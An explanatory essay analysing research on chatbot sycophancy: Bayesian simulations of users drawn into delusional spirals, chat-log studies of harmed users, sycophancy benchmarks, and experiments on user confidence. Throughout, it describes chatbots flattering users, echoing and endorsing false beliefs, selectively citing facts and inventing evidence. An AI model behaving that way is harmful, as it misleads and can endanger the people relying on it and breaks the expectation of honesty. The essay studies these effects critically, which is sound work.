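Her confidence depends only on how many more replies she has heard for danger than for safety. With 12 more, her odds are 1.5 to the 12th power, or about 130 to 1, and she is 99.2% sure of the falsehood. With 11 more, she is 98.9% sure. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if she reaches 99% confidence in the false answer at any point within 100 rounds. They chose 99% to represent the confidence at which someone might act dangerously on a false belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

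### How often the naive user spirals

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare, though a run of misleading facts could still cause one by chance. Spirals were significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users spiralled. The facts then had no effect on what the chatbot said, so users were as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

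A chatbot that makes things up could mislead people even if it didn't favour their opinions. To separate this effect from sycophancy, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that, with probability π, makes a random claim regardless of the facts or what the user said. This chatbot also caused spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero.

Chandra and colleagues show the rates between the extremes as a graph. The table gives approximate values calculated from the rules above.

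| Sycophancy or error rate (π) | Spirals with the sycophantic chatbot | Spirals with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 23% |

Random errors do less harm because they don't build on each other. If an error makes the user more worried about vaccines, the next error is as likely to reassure her as to worry her further. But if a sycophantic reply makes her more worried, she is more likely to voice that worry in the next round, which makes the chatbot more likely to support it.

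We can calculate the point at which this feedback overwhelms the truthful replies. If b is the user's belief in the false answer, the chance that the next reply supports it is

π × b + (1 − π) × 0.4

This is more than one half when b is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/π. At a sycophancy rate of 0.5, the threshold is a belief of 60%, which the user reaches after a single misleading reply. Above that threshold, each further reply pushes her towards the falsehood on average.

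If π is below 1/6, there is no tipping point. Even a user who is certain of the falsehood gets more replies against it than for it, so someone who reaches 99% confidence in it will tend to recover if she keeps talking. Chandra and colleagues count everyone who reaches that level at any point, including those who later recover, so PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users MIT model finds* wrongly describes the danger at π = 0.1 as users ending the conversation with 99% confidence in something false.

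When every reply is sycophantic, users reach 99% confidence in one of the two answers after about 17 rounds on average. Chandra and colleagues attribute their choice of answer to the opinion they express first, and this explanation is mostly right. By calculation, about 74% of these users become certain of the opinion they voiced first. The rest switch to the other answer in the early rounds, while they are still unsure.

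### When the chatbot only tells the truth

Chandra and colleagues next tested whether stopping the chatbot from making things up would help. Their factual sycophant can only select among true facts. It represents a chatbot that looks up and cites sources but is still rewarded in training for pleasing users.

Catastrophic spirals became much less common, but even at π = 0.1 they were still significantly more frequent than with an impartial chatbot. By the same kind of calculation as before, the naive user spirals in about 6% of conversations at π = 0.5 and 15% at π = 1, compared with 31% and 50% for a chatbot that can also invent facts.

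The following worked calculation for π = 1 shows how true facts can mislead her. Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous. The chatbot fails to find a supporting fact only if both facts favour safety, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It therefore supports her false opinion in 64% of such rounds. If she says that vaccines are safe, the reply favours danger only if both facts do, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The overall chance that the next reply favours danger is

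0.64 × b + 0.16 × (1 − b) = 0.16 + 0.48b

At the start, when b (her belief in the falsehood) is 50%, the chance of a reply for danger is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so the average user begins by moving towards the truth. The chance exceeds one half once b is above about 71%, which happens as soon as she has heard three more replies for danger than for safety. Each reply shifts the logarithm of her odds by the same amount in one direction or the other, so above that level it drifts towards the falsehood on average.

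Restricting the chatbot to true facts also protects the user less when it has more facts to choose from. Chandra and colleagues used two for convenience. With five, the user starts drifting towards the falsehood when her belief in the truth is below about 46%, and with ten, when it is below 49.7%. A factual sycophant with ten facts is almost as dangerous as one that can invent them, because it can nearly always find a true fact that supports the user's view. The simulations may therefore understate the risk from a chatbot that can search the web for support, at least on subjects where the evidence is mixed.

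### Open questions and outlandish beliefs

Chandra and colleagues wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. But their simulated user starts out 50% sure of the false answer, and few people would start out anywhere near that sure of what Torres came to believe.

They report that users who start out more confident in the truth spiral less often, but that this doesn't change how the different chatbots compare. At π = 0.5, a user who starts out 50% sure of the truth has about a 31% chance of a catastrophic spiral. If she starts out 77% sure, the chance is at most 4%. If she starts out about 99% sure, it is roughly two in a million, even in a conversation of unlimited length.

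A user who is confident of the truth is safe in this model because she usually states it and the sycophantic chatbot agrees. Real people don't necessarily state views in proportion to how strongly they believe them. Someone might keep returning to an unlikely theory because it is exciting or frightening. Suppose a user thinks a false theory has a 1% chance of being right but states it as her opinion in every round. At π = 0.5, 70% of the replies would support it, and she would reach 99% confidence after about 58 rounds on average.

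So the model explains how an agreeable chatbot can sway an undecided user. Explaining how people come to hold outlandish beliefs requires a further assumption about why they keep raising ideas they initially think are improbable.

### What makes a reasoner ideal?

Chandra and colleagues claim in their paper's title that sycophantic chatbots can mislead "ideal Bayesians". United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* takes this to mean the most epistemically rigorous users, and PPC Land calls the user "Bayes-optimal". The naive user applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but the rule requires a likelihood for each reply, and she derives hers from a false description of the chatbot, as the user in Batista and Griffiths's model did.

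That false description accounts for nearly all the harm. Suppose the user started with even odds and knew exactly how the chatbot chose its replies, including the value of π. Her odds on the false answer would rise in some conversations and fall in others, but their average across conversations would stay at 1 to 1. Odds can't be negative, so they could reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99. She therefore couldn't spiral 31% or 50% of the time.

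When the factual sycophant at π = 1 agrees with the user, the likelihood ratio in favor of her opinion is only about 1.31, as the first section showed. It disagrees only when both facts contradict her opinion, so the ratio against her opinion is then 2.25. The naive user assigns a ratio of 1.5 to both replies, which gives agreement too much weight and disagreement too little.

She also had evidence that something was wrong. At π = 1, a chatbot that can invent facts always agrees with her, while an impartial chatbot would agree with 20 messages in a row in fewer than one conversation in 27,000. But the naive user is certain from the start that the chatbot is impartial, so no amount of agreement can make her suspicious. Most people would not call that ideal reasoning, even though it follows Bayes' rule.

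Chandra and colleagues make the stronger claim that their ideal Bayesian models give an upper bound on how well people can resist sycophantic chatbots. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* concludes that real people should be expected to do worse. This doesn't follow for the naive user. The crowd workers and radiologists discussed two sections earlier gave an AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight. If the naive user did the same, she would need 46 net confirmations instead of 12 to reach 99%. At π = 0.5, her chance of spiralling would fall from about 31% to at most 18%. Her distrust would protect her, even though it would be irrational if the chatbot were impartial.

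The claim fits better with Chandra and colleagues' other simulated user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to infer how sycophantic it is. The naive user still supports the more modest conclusion that confidence can inflate without wishful thinking or bad arithmetic. A mistaken assumption about the source is enough, and many people who have never heard of sycophancy could reasonably make it.

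### Is this persuasion bias?

The naive user's mistake resembles persuasion bias because she also treats a dependent message as independent. Her stated opinion affects the reply, but she interprets the reply as though the chatbot would have said the same thing regardless. In both cases, confidence grows faster than the evidence justifies.

But persuasion bias concerns repetition, and Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't require any. The chatbot can tell the user something new in every round, and her mistake is to overlook that it selected or invented the claim to suit her.

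The two errors therefore need different corrections. A person with persuasion bias could in principle fix her estimate by tracing each message to its origin and counting it once. A naive user with a perfect memory could do this and still spiral, because she would take every reply as a new fact. She would instead have to consider what the chatbot would have told her if she had expressed the opposite view.

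Persuasion bias also needs some initial evidence to exaggerate. In the earlier example, the driver had heard her car's hum change in turns before the chatbot echoed her diagnosis. The naive user starts with no evidence and thinks both possibilities equally likely, so her first opinion is effectively random, but a sycophantic chatbot can still make her nearly certain of it.

### Criticism and alternative models

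Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) object in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* that earlier models, including Chandra and colleagues', rely on heuristic arguments to explain how users move from doubt to delusion. Simulations indeed show how often users spiral, not exactly where the feedback takes over. But the tipping points above follow directly from Chandra and colleagues' rules, so finding them doesn't require a different model.

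The model that Ghosh and colleagues propose tracks the logarithm of the user's odds on the false belief, which they call H. For a user with no initial leaning,

rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh H

Here sinh H is (e^H − e^−H)/2, which grows very quickly as H moves away from zero. The term aH is the push from sycophancy, where a is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by her appetite for flattery. The other term pulls her back towards indecision, with a strength that depends on r, the rate at which she wavers between the two views.

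She returns to being undecided if a is less than 2r, and settles on one side or the other if a is greater than 2r. With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1, and at a = 2 she ends up about 90% confident in one of the two views. In Chandra and colleagues' model at π = 1, her confidence would instead keep rising towards 100%.

This may describe some real people better, but it isn't a model of a perfect reasoner. A Bayesian who receives no new evidence keeps her current belief, whereas this user's belief drifts back to where it started. Her appetite for flattery is also built into the equation, so the model can't show whether someone without that appetite could still be misled by her own false assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues chose the values of a and r for illustration rather than estimating them from real conversations.

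They suggest a practical test that suits the naive user's problem. A user can start several separate conversations about a question she is undecided on, leaning slightly in a different direction each time. If the chatbot offers conflicting evidence depending on how she leans, it may be sycophantic.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) offers some evidence that users and chatbots influence each other in real conversations. It analyses about 390,000 messages. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the messages significantly better than one without the chatbot's influence on the user, which is consistent with the feedback that Chandra and colleagues describe. But with so many messages, even a weak influence could produce a significant result, and the comparison doesn't show how users reasoned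 about what they read.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that research on feedback between users and chatbots focuses on how particular beliefs become stronger and neglects how constant affirmation may change a person's sense of reality. Chandra and colleagues accept that their question is narrow. They note that people described as having "AI psychosis" often also spend excessive time with the chatbot and withdraw from others, which their model does not cover.

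## Does knowing about sycophancy protect a perfect reasoner?

The naive user gets into trouble because she assumes the chatbot is impartial, but real cases give some reason to doubt that warning her would be enough. Chandra and colleagues note that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and kept spiralling anyway. To test whether even a perfect reasoner could have this problem, the researchers simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and infers how sycophantic it is from its replies.

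### Who models whom

The model has four levels, each built on the one before:

- Level 0 is the impartial chatbot.
- Level 1 is the naive user, who assumes she is talking to the level 0 chatbot.
- Level 2 is the sycophantic chatbot, which chooses its validating replies according to how a level 1 user would react to them.
- Level 3 is the informed user, who knows she is talking to a level 2 chatbot.

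The only thing the informed user doesn't know about the chatbot is π, the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. She starts with a uniform prior, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so her average estimate is 50%. After each reply, she uses Bayes' rule to revise her beliefs about vaccines and about π together, because agreement could mean that she is right or that the chatbot is sycophantic.

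### What one reply tells her

Suppose the informed user is undecided and says that vaccines are dangerous. A sycophantic reply will agree with her whatever the truth is. An impartial one will agree 60% of the time if she is right and 40% of the time if she is wrong. The overall chance of agreement is therefore

π + 0.6 × (1 − π) if she is right

π + 0.4 × (1 − π) if she is wrong

Averaged over her prior for π, these come to 80% and 70%. Agreement has a likelihood ratio of 80/70, or about 1.14, and raises her belief in her opinion from 50% to 53.3%. The naive user's belief would rise to 60%. Agreement also makes the informed user more suspicious, raising her average estimate of π from 50% to 55.6%.

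If the chatbot disagrees, she knows that this reply was impartial, because a sycophantic one would have agreed. She therefore gives it the full ratio of 1.5 against her opinion, instead of discounting it as she does agreement. Her belief falls to 40%, and her estimate of π falls to 33.3%.

### Why constant agreement stops working

The table shows what happens if the user keeps stating the same opinion and the chatbot agrees every time.

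| Agreeing replies in a row | Naive user's belief | Informed user's belief | Informed user's estimate of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 53.3% | 56% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 58.9% | 72% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 59.9% | 82% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 60.0% | 90% |

The informed user's belief never goes above 60%, however long the run lasts. After n agreeing replies, her odds are

1.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − 0.4ⁿ⁺¹)

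which is always less than 1.5. Each reply makes her surer that the chatbot agrees with everything, so the next one tells her less. If she changes her opinion along the way and the chatbot agrees with that too, her belief still stays between 40% and 60%. A chatbot that always agrees and can invent facts therefore never causes a catastrophic spiral in an informed user.

A chatbot that sometimes disagrees is more dangerous to her, because she trusts it more after it disagrees. Suppose she first says that vaccines are safe, and the chatbot replies with a fact that suggests they are dangerous. Her belief that they are dangerous rises to 60%, and her estimate of π falls to 33.3%. If she then says that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot agrees, she gives its agreement a ratio of 1.22 instead of 1.14, and her belief rises to 64.7%. The chatbot's impartial replies make its sycophantic ones more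 persuasive, even though it never plans beyond the current reply and so doesn't disagree in order to win her trust.

### How often informed users spiral

Chandra and colleagues repeated their simulations with informed users. The axis on their charts ends at 1.5% for these users, compared with 60% for naive users, so knowing about sycophancy prevents most spirals.

Knowing about sycophancy doesn't prevent all spirals. With a chatbot that can invent facts, spirals were significantly more common at sycophancy rates (π) from 0.1 to 0.5 than with an impartial chatbot. The spiral rate declined from π = 0.6 upwards, because the informed user quickly detects such frequent sycophancy. Fanous and colleagues (2025), whom Chandra and colleagues cite as a rough guide to real chatbots, measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in several leading models, which is around the point where the decline begins.

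Chandra and colleagues also paired the informed user with the chatbot that makes random errors. This chatbot generally caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one, except when π was 0.8 or higher. They suggest that frequent sycophancy is easy to spot because the replies follow the user's messages, whereas frequent random errors leave her with too little reliable information to check the chatbot against.

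Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, wrote a separate version of the simulation and found even fewer spirals. After 50 rounds, fewer than 0.2% of informed users were 99% sure of the falsehood at any value of π tested. With only 800 to 1,500 conversations per setting, that is at most two users in each. The sample is large enough to confirm that spirals are rare, but too small to show whether sycophancy makes them more common.

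### When the chatbot can only use true facts

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced spirals among naive users but increased them among informed users. The informed users' rate of spiralling rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline from π = 0.2, though it stayed well below the rate for naive users.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect statistically when a chatbot selects true facts than when it makes things up. A calculation using their rules supports this, based on how one reply affects an undecided user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic.

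| First reply | Her belief in her stated opinion | Her estimate of π |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, chatbot can invent facts | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| Agreement, chatbot limited to true facts | 58.1% | 53.2% |
| Disagreement, chatbot can invent facts | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Disagreement, chatbot limited to true facts | 36.8% | 44.7% |

Agreement from the factual sycophant raises her suspicion by about 3 points instead of 6 and moves her opinion by 8 points instead of 3.

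But some of the extra movement in her opinion is justified. True facts carry information even if the chatbot has selected them, and a user who knows how the selection works can use that information. Suppose she knows that π = 1. When a factual sycophant disagrees with her, she can infer that it looked at two facts and that neither supported her. This makes its replies more informative to her than an impartial chatbot's. She would reach 99% confidence in the truth in under 50 rounds on average, compared with 60 with a chatbot she knew was impartial.

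The rate of spirals is therefore a poor measure of how well an informed user is doing. With an inventing chatbot at π = 1, she never spirals, but she also never learns anything about vaccines. With a factual sycophant, she may become sure of the falsehood, but she is much more likely to become sure of the truth.

### Protection through ignorance

Chandra and colleagues' averages for the inventing chatbot show the same downside. Informed users learned roughly how sycophantic their chatbot was. When π was low, they kept listening and became more confident in the truth, but when it was high, they discounted what they heard and their confidence stayed near 50%.

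Konigsberg argues that sycophancy also affects people other than the user. In an extension of the model, each user talks to the chatbot and then has a ten-round conversation with a listener, who takes what the user says as honest evidence. Listeners' average belief in the truth was lower when the chatbot had been fully sycophantic than when it had been impartial, by 11.4 percentage points if the users were naive and 9.8 if they were informed. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but pass on nearly as much bias as naive ones.

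"Bias" is a misleading word for what the informed users pass on. At π = 1, their beliefs all lie between 40% and 60% and lean neither way on average, so their listeners are less sure of the truth mainly because the users had nothing to teach them. Naive users do pass on delusions, but about half of these users are certain of the truth and half of the falsehood, so their influence largely cancels out when averaged across listeners. The result is better evidence that sycophancy deprives people of knowledge they would otherwise have shared than that well-informed users spread false beliefs.

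### A limit of one in 99

Chandra and colleagues' rules also imply a limit on how often an informed user can spiral, although the researchers don't derive it. The limit follows from Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, and requires that chatbots' values of π actually be spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the user's prior.

Imagine many informed users, each talking to a chatbot drawn from that range, in a world where vaccines are safe. They start with odds of 1 to 1 and say that vaccines are dangerous. Across all the chatbots, 70% of replies agree, which raises the odds on danger to 8/7. The other 30% disagree, which lowers the odds to 2/3. The average is

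0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1

The average odds on the falsehood also stay at 1 in every later round, whatever the users say. We saw earlier that this protects a user who knows π exactly, but here she only needs the right prior for π.

As in that case, at most 1/99 of the users, or about 1.01%, can reach odds of 99 to 1 on the falsehood, even if the conversations go on forever. The same limit applies to a factual sycophant, since the argument depends only on the user knowing how the chatbot works.

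By this measure, sycophancy can therefore do little harm to informed users. About 0.7% of naive users spiral within 100 rounds even when the chatbot is as impartial as they think. Averaged over π, the rate for informed users can exceed that by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

The 1.01% limit applies to the average across values of π, so the rate for a particular value can exceed it. If every real chatbot had a sycophancy rate between 0.5 and 0.7, a range to which the user gives only a 20% probability, the same argument would allow an average of up to 5/99, or about 5%. The published rates are all far below that. They are also consistent with the 1.01% limit, because the axis ends at 1.5% and the average can be below the limit even if the rates for some values of π are above it.

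### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues explain the remaining spirals by comparing them to a well-known result in economics. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

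The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, so she correctly gives each of these 60 people a 50% chance of being guilty, and she convicts them all. She knows the other 40 are innocent. Her average belief in guilt is still 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, but she convicts twice as many people as she would if she knew the truth.

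A judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy has beliefs that are right on average, but they can still cross her threshold for conviction often. The same applies to a user who knows the chatbot is sycophantic, because a catastrophic spiral is also defined by a threshold. The comparison is inexact because the prosecutor designs the whole investigation to produce convictions, while the chatbot only supports whatever the user has just said.

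The example also makes persuasion look more powerful than it would be at the threshold Chandra and colleagues use. If the judge convicted only when she was 99% sure, the prosecutor could get just 0.3 innocent people convicted along with the 30 guilty ones, raising the conviction rate from 30% to 30.3%.

An informed user has less protection when her threshold for acting is lower. Someone might cancel a vaccination when she is only 75% sure that it is dangerous, or at odds of 3 to 1. The chance that she ever wrongly becomes that sure is at most one in three, instead of one in 99. But sycophancy may not cause most of these errors, because the facts are so unreliable that even an impartial chatbot would eventually leave about 30% of the users who trusted it wrongly 75% sure.

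### Small rates and a billion users

Chandra and colleagues warn that even a very slight increase in spirals could be dangerous at scale. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

The arithmetic is right, and a company with a billion users should care about an increase of 0.1 percentage points. But only the increase matters, because some people will be confidently wrong however they get their information. If a billion perfectly calibrated people each held one belief with 99% confidence, 10 million of them would be wrong.

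The simulated rates are also for a question on which the user starts out undecided. If she starts out 99% sure of the truth, her odds on the falsehood have to rise from 1/99 to 99, or 9,801-fold, for her to become 99% sure of the falsehood. By the same argument as before, this can happen to at most one user in 9,801, which is still about 100,000 in a billion. People also ask chatbots about many subjects, and each is another chance to be misled. So Altman's point is a good reason to take small effects seriously, but we can't use the model to work out how many people are affected.

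### What counts as a warning

Chandra and colleagues use the informed user to represent the effect of an awareness campaign, which might include journalism, public service messages or mandatory warnings on AI products. But she knows far more than any such campaign could tell her. She fully understands the chatbot's strategy, including how it uses her latest message to choose a reply, whether it can invent facts and how often true facts support the wrong conclusion. She has to work out only one number, which stays the same throughout the conversation.

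Real labels provide much less information. PPC Land points out that the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, require chatbots to disclose that they are artificial but don't address how they select their replies. A user who learns only that she is talking to a machine has no reason to treat its agreement differently from its disagreement.

Konigsberg mentions another common warning, a banner reminding users that the AI may produce inaccurate information. Suppose a user takes it seriously enough to assume that half of all replies are random. She then gives each reply a likelihood ratio of 1.22 instead of 1.5, and needs 23 net confirmations instead of 12 to become 99% sure. If the chatbot is actually sycophantic half the time, she still has about a 20% chance of a catastrophic spiral within 100 rounds. The chance is about 31% for a naive user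 and less than 1.5% for an informed one.

The banner helps the user much less than knowing the chatbot's strategy because it describes the wrong fault. It leads her to discount the chatbot's disagreement as much as its agreement, even though she can trust a sycophantic chatbot when it disagrees with her.

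## Is echoing what makes real users overconfident?

The simulated users became overconfident because their designers chose how often the chatbot echoed them and how they interpreted its replies. With real users, researchers have to find out both. They also have to rule out other causes, because a long conversation with a chatbot can make a person more confident in several ways that don't involve counting the same evidence twice.

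### Echoes in the chat logs of harmed users

The most detailed record of echoing comes from the chat logs of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from these logs. They drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviour and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to each message. Where the logs identified the chatbot, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o.

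One code, "reflective summary", covers replies that restate the user's messages to show understanding. It excludes summaries the user asked for and replies that add much new content, so it comes close to pure restatement. Gemini labeled 36.3% of chatbot messages as reflective summaries, averaged across participants. It labeled 37.5% as ascribing grand significance to the user or their ideas. One chatbot told a user that his insight was the kind of thing that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

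Both figures are probably too high. When human raters checked a sample, they confirmed only three of Gemini's nine labels for reflective summaries and four of its 13 for ascribing grand significance. If the same proportions held throughout the logs, each behaviour would appear in about 12% of messages. The samples are too small for a precise correction, and Moore and colleagues suspect that Gemini was right in one of the disputed cases. The raters confirmed 15 of the 18 sampled labels for positive affirmation, which includes endorsing the user's views. Gemini found this behaviour in 65% of messages, so endorsement seems to have been much more common than bare restatement.

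These rates come from conversations that researchers selected because they involved harm. Moore and colleagues recruited many participants through a support group and dropped logs that showed no signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of unharmed users, who may have received just as many echoes. Echoing accompanied the delusions in these logs, but we can't tell from them whether it caused the delusions or is equally common elsewhere.

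### How far current chatbots bend towards the user

Benchmarks test chatbots on the same questions whether or not anyone has been harmed. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues found an overall sycophancy rate of 58.2%, but companies have since replaced the models they tested. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested the newer GPT-5.4-mini on a set of opinion questions. The model agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time without special instructions, 54.8% when told to be objective, and 89.5% when told to be strongly sycophantic. If users' views were evenly split between two options, a chatbot that ignored those views would still agree with them half the time, so 50% is a better baseline than zero.

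Rates of agreement don't show how far a user's opinion moves a reply. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured this for 18 models in August 2026. They took 349 claims and generated about 32 prompts for each, written by imaginary users who ranged from sceptical to convinced. Other language models then judged how much confidence each prompt and each reply expressed. For every claim, the researchers fitted a line:

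log odds in the reply = constant + β × log odds in the prompt

The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. A score of zero means a chatbot's expressed confidence doesn't depend on the user's attitude. Botas and colleagues removed prompts that contained new evidence, so a positive score indicates that the chatbot is echoing the user rather than responding to new evidence.

We can use the score to estimate how much a chatbot could inflate the driver's confidence. Suppose she is 75% sure (odds of 3 to 1) that her bearing is worn, and the chatbot would have been undecided if she hadn't revealed her view. At a score of 28, revealing it shifts the odds in the chatbot's reply to 3 to the power 0.28, or 1.36 to 1. If she treats this as independent evidence, her odds rise to 4.08 to 1. The last column assumes that she reveals her new confidence each time and that β stays the same.

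| Chatbot and type of request | Pander Score | Her confidence after one reply | After four replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, conversation | 1 | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, conversation | 7 | 76.4% | 80.8% |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, conversation | 28 | 80.3% | 95.0% |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, assigned task | 70 | 86.6% | Over 99.9% |

Her confidence should stay at 75% in every row. The complete echo in the first section, which raised it to 90% in one step, corresponds to a score of 100. Most current chatbots score far below that in ordinary conversation, but even a modest echo can compound if the user then expresses her inflated confidence to the chatbot.

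The exact scores depend partly on which model wrote the prompts. Botas and colleagues used two models, and every chatbot scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on one model's prompts than on the other's. The chatbots' ranking changed much less. Botas and colleagues tested only single replies, so the last column of the table is an extrapolation.

Later conversation could make the echo stronger or weaker. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested GPT-5.4-mini with simulated users who repeatedly challenged its answers. The model's accuracy was 59.6% without special instructions and 81.9% when it was told to be objective. 404 Media describes a test in which five chatbots talked to a simulated user with signs of delusion, and the safer chatbots became more cautious as the conversations went on.

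Scores have fallen between generations in some model families. Google's Flash models went from 26 to 23 to 16, and xAI's Grok models from 35 to 19 to 14. Older measurements may therefore overstate how much a current chatbot echoes its users. But a low score doesn't rule out selective use of facts. The ordinary chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Such a chatbot could express suitably moderate confidence and still leave out much of the case against the user's view.

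All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task than when she asked a question, even though Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where accuracy mattered. Claude Fable 5's score was 1 for questions and 19 for tasks. So a driver who asks for a letter telling her garage that the bearing is worn may get a stronger echo than one who asks whether it is worn.

### When the chatbot overcounts the user's claim

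A chatbot can also give a user's claim too much weight. In *BASIL* (2025), Atwell and colleagues compare changes in models' stated probabilities with the changes that Bayes' rule allows. They find that models move too far towards what the user believes.

Suppose the driver tells the chatbot about the change in the hum, which is evidence with a ratio of 3. The chatbot has separate evidence from repair records with a ratio of 2, so it should combine the two and report odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. The driver should adopt this figure as it is, because it already includes her observation. If she treats it as a separate opinion and multiplies it by her own 3, she reaches 18 to 1, or 95%. She can therefore count her evidence twice even when the chatbot weighs it correctly.

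Now suppose the chatbot overcounts her observation, giving it a ratio of 9 instead of 3. It reports odds of 18 to 1, so the driver becomes 95% confident even if she correctly adopts its answer without adding anything. If she also counts her observation again, she reaches 54 to 1, or 98%. A user's overconfidence therefore doesn't prove persuasion bias, because she may have correctly adopted an overconfident reply.

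### Does confidence rise?

Several experiments have found that people who talk to sycophantic chatbots end up surer of their views than people who talk to critical ones. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* notes that the research covered four highly polarised issues and that standard models had no effect on attitudes. Only models explicitly told to be sycophantic, or the opposite, shifted attitudes, and they did so only sometimes.

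In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied personal conflicts in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants read about a conflict and then saw an AI reply that either affirmed the user's actions or took the less favourable view that most people held. In the second, they discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Sycophantic AI left people more confident that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The sycophantic chatbot in the second experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

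But a gap in confidence between users of two chatbots doesn't show that either chatbot made anyone more confident. If people start out 75% sure, and a sycophantic chatbot leaves them there while a critical one lowers them to 60%, the gap is 15 points even though nobody has become more confident. To tell whether a chatbot raised confidence, researchers need a group that gets no reply. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* points out that Cheng and colleagues did not compare sycophantic AI with no AI.

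Criticism seems to account for part of such gaps. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. People who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. A sycophantic chatbot may therefore leave people overconfident mainly by failing to correct them. Batista and Griffiths suggested the same about the chatbot in their number puzzle.

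*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did include a group without a chatbot. People who used the ordinary chatbot were more confident than that group that they had made the best decision, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in tasks that depended on their own preferences. They were also 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in the tasks where accuracy could be measured, so at least some of their extra confidence was probably justified. But confidence and accuracy are measured on different scales, so the similar size of the increases doesn't show that people stayed well calibrated.

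This rise in confidence also doesn't look much like persuasion bias. Echoing should make people surer of what they already thought, but these people moved away from their initial leanings. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite.

There is therefore reasonably good evidence that sycophantic chatbots leave people more confident than critical chatbots do, but much weaker evidence that ordinary chatbots make people more confident than they have reason to be.

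### Other explanations for a rise in confidence

Flattery could raise a user's confidence even if she makes no mistake about the evidence. A user who is told she is brilliant may trust her judgement more in general. In the harmed users' logs, chatbots often rephrased a user's idea and then told her how special it made her, so the effects of praise and restatement are hard to separate. All 19 users also expressed affection for the chatbot.

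A result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic kept people's choices closer to their initial leanings than the ordinary one did, yet people enjoyed it less and found it less useful, so enjoyment can't explain its greater effect on their choices. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) links chatbots' failure to intervene with deluded users to the chatbots' growing acceptance of the users' premises, not to emotional validation. This suggests that making chatbots less warm won't necessarily make them challenge false beliefs, though it doesn't show why users become confident.

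Familiarity is harder to rule out. A sycophantic reply usually repeats the user's claim more often than a critical one does, and repetition alone could make the claim feel truer. None of the experiments above held the amount of repetition constant while changing only what users believed about its source.

Chatbots can also invent evidence. One person in the logs came to believe he had found a way to see into the future after a chatbot gave him an incorrect explanation of physics. He may have weighed the explanation sensibly, given that he thought it was true. The chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment on recalled conflicts had less opportunity to invent evidence, because it had only participants' accounts of the conflicts. It could still guess at the other person's motives.

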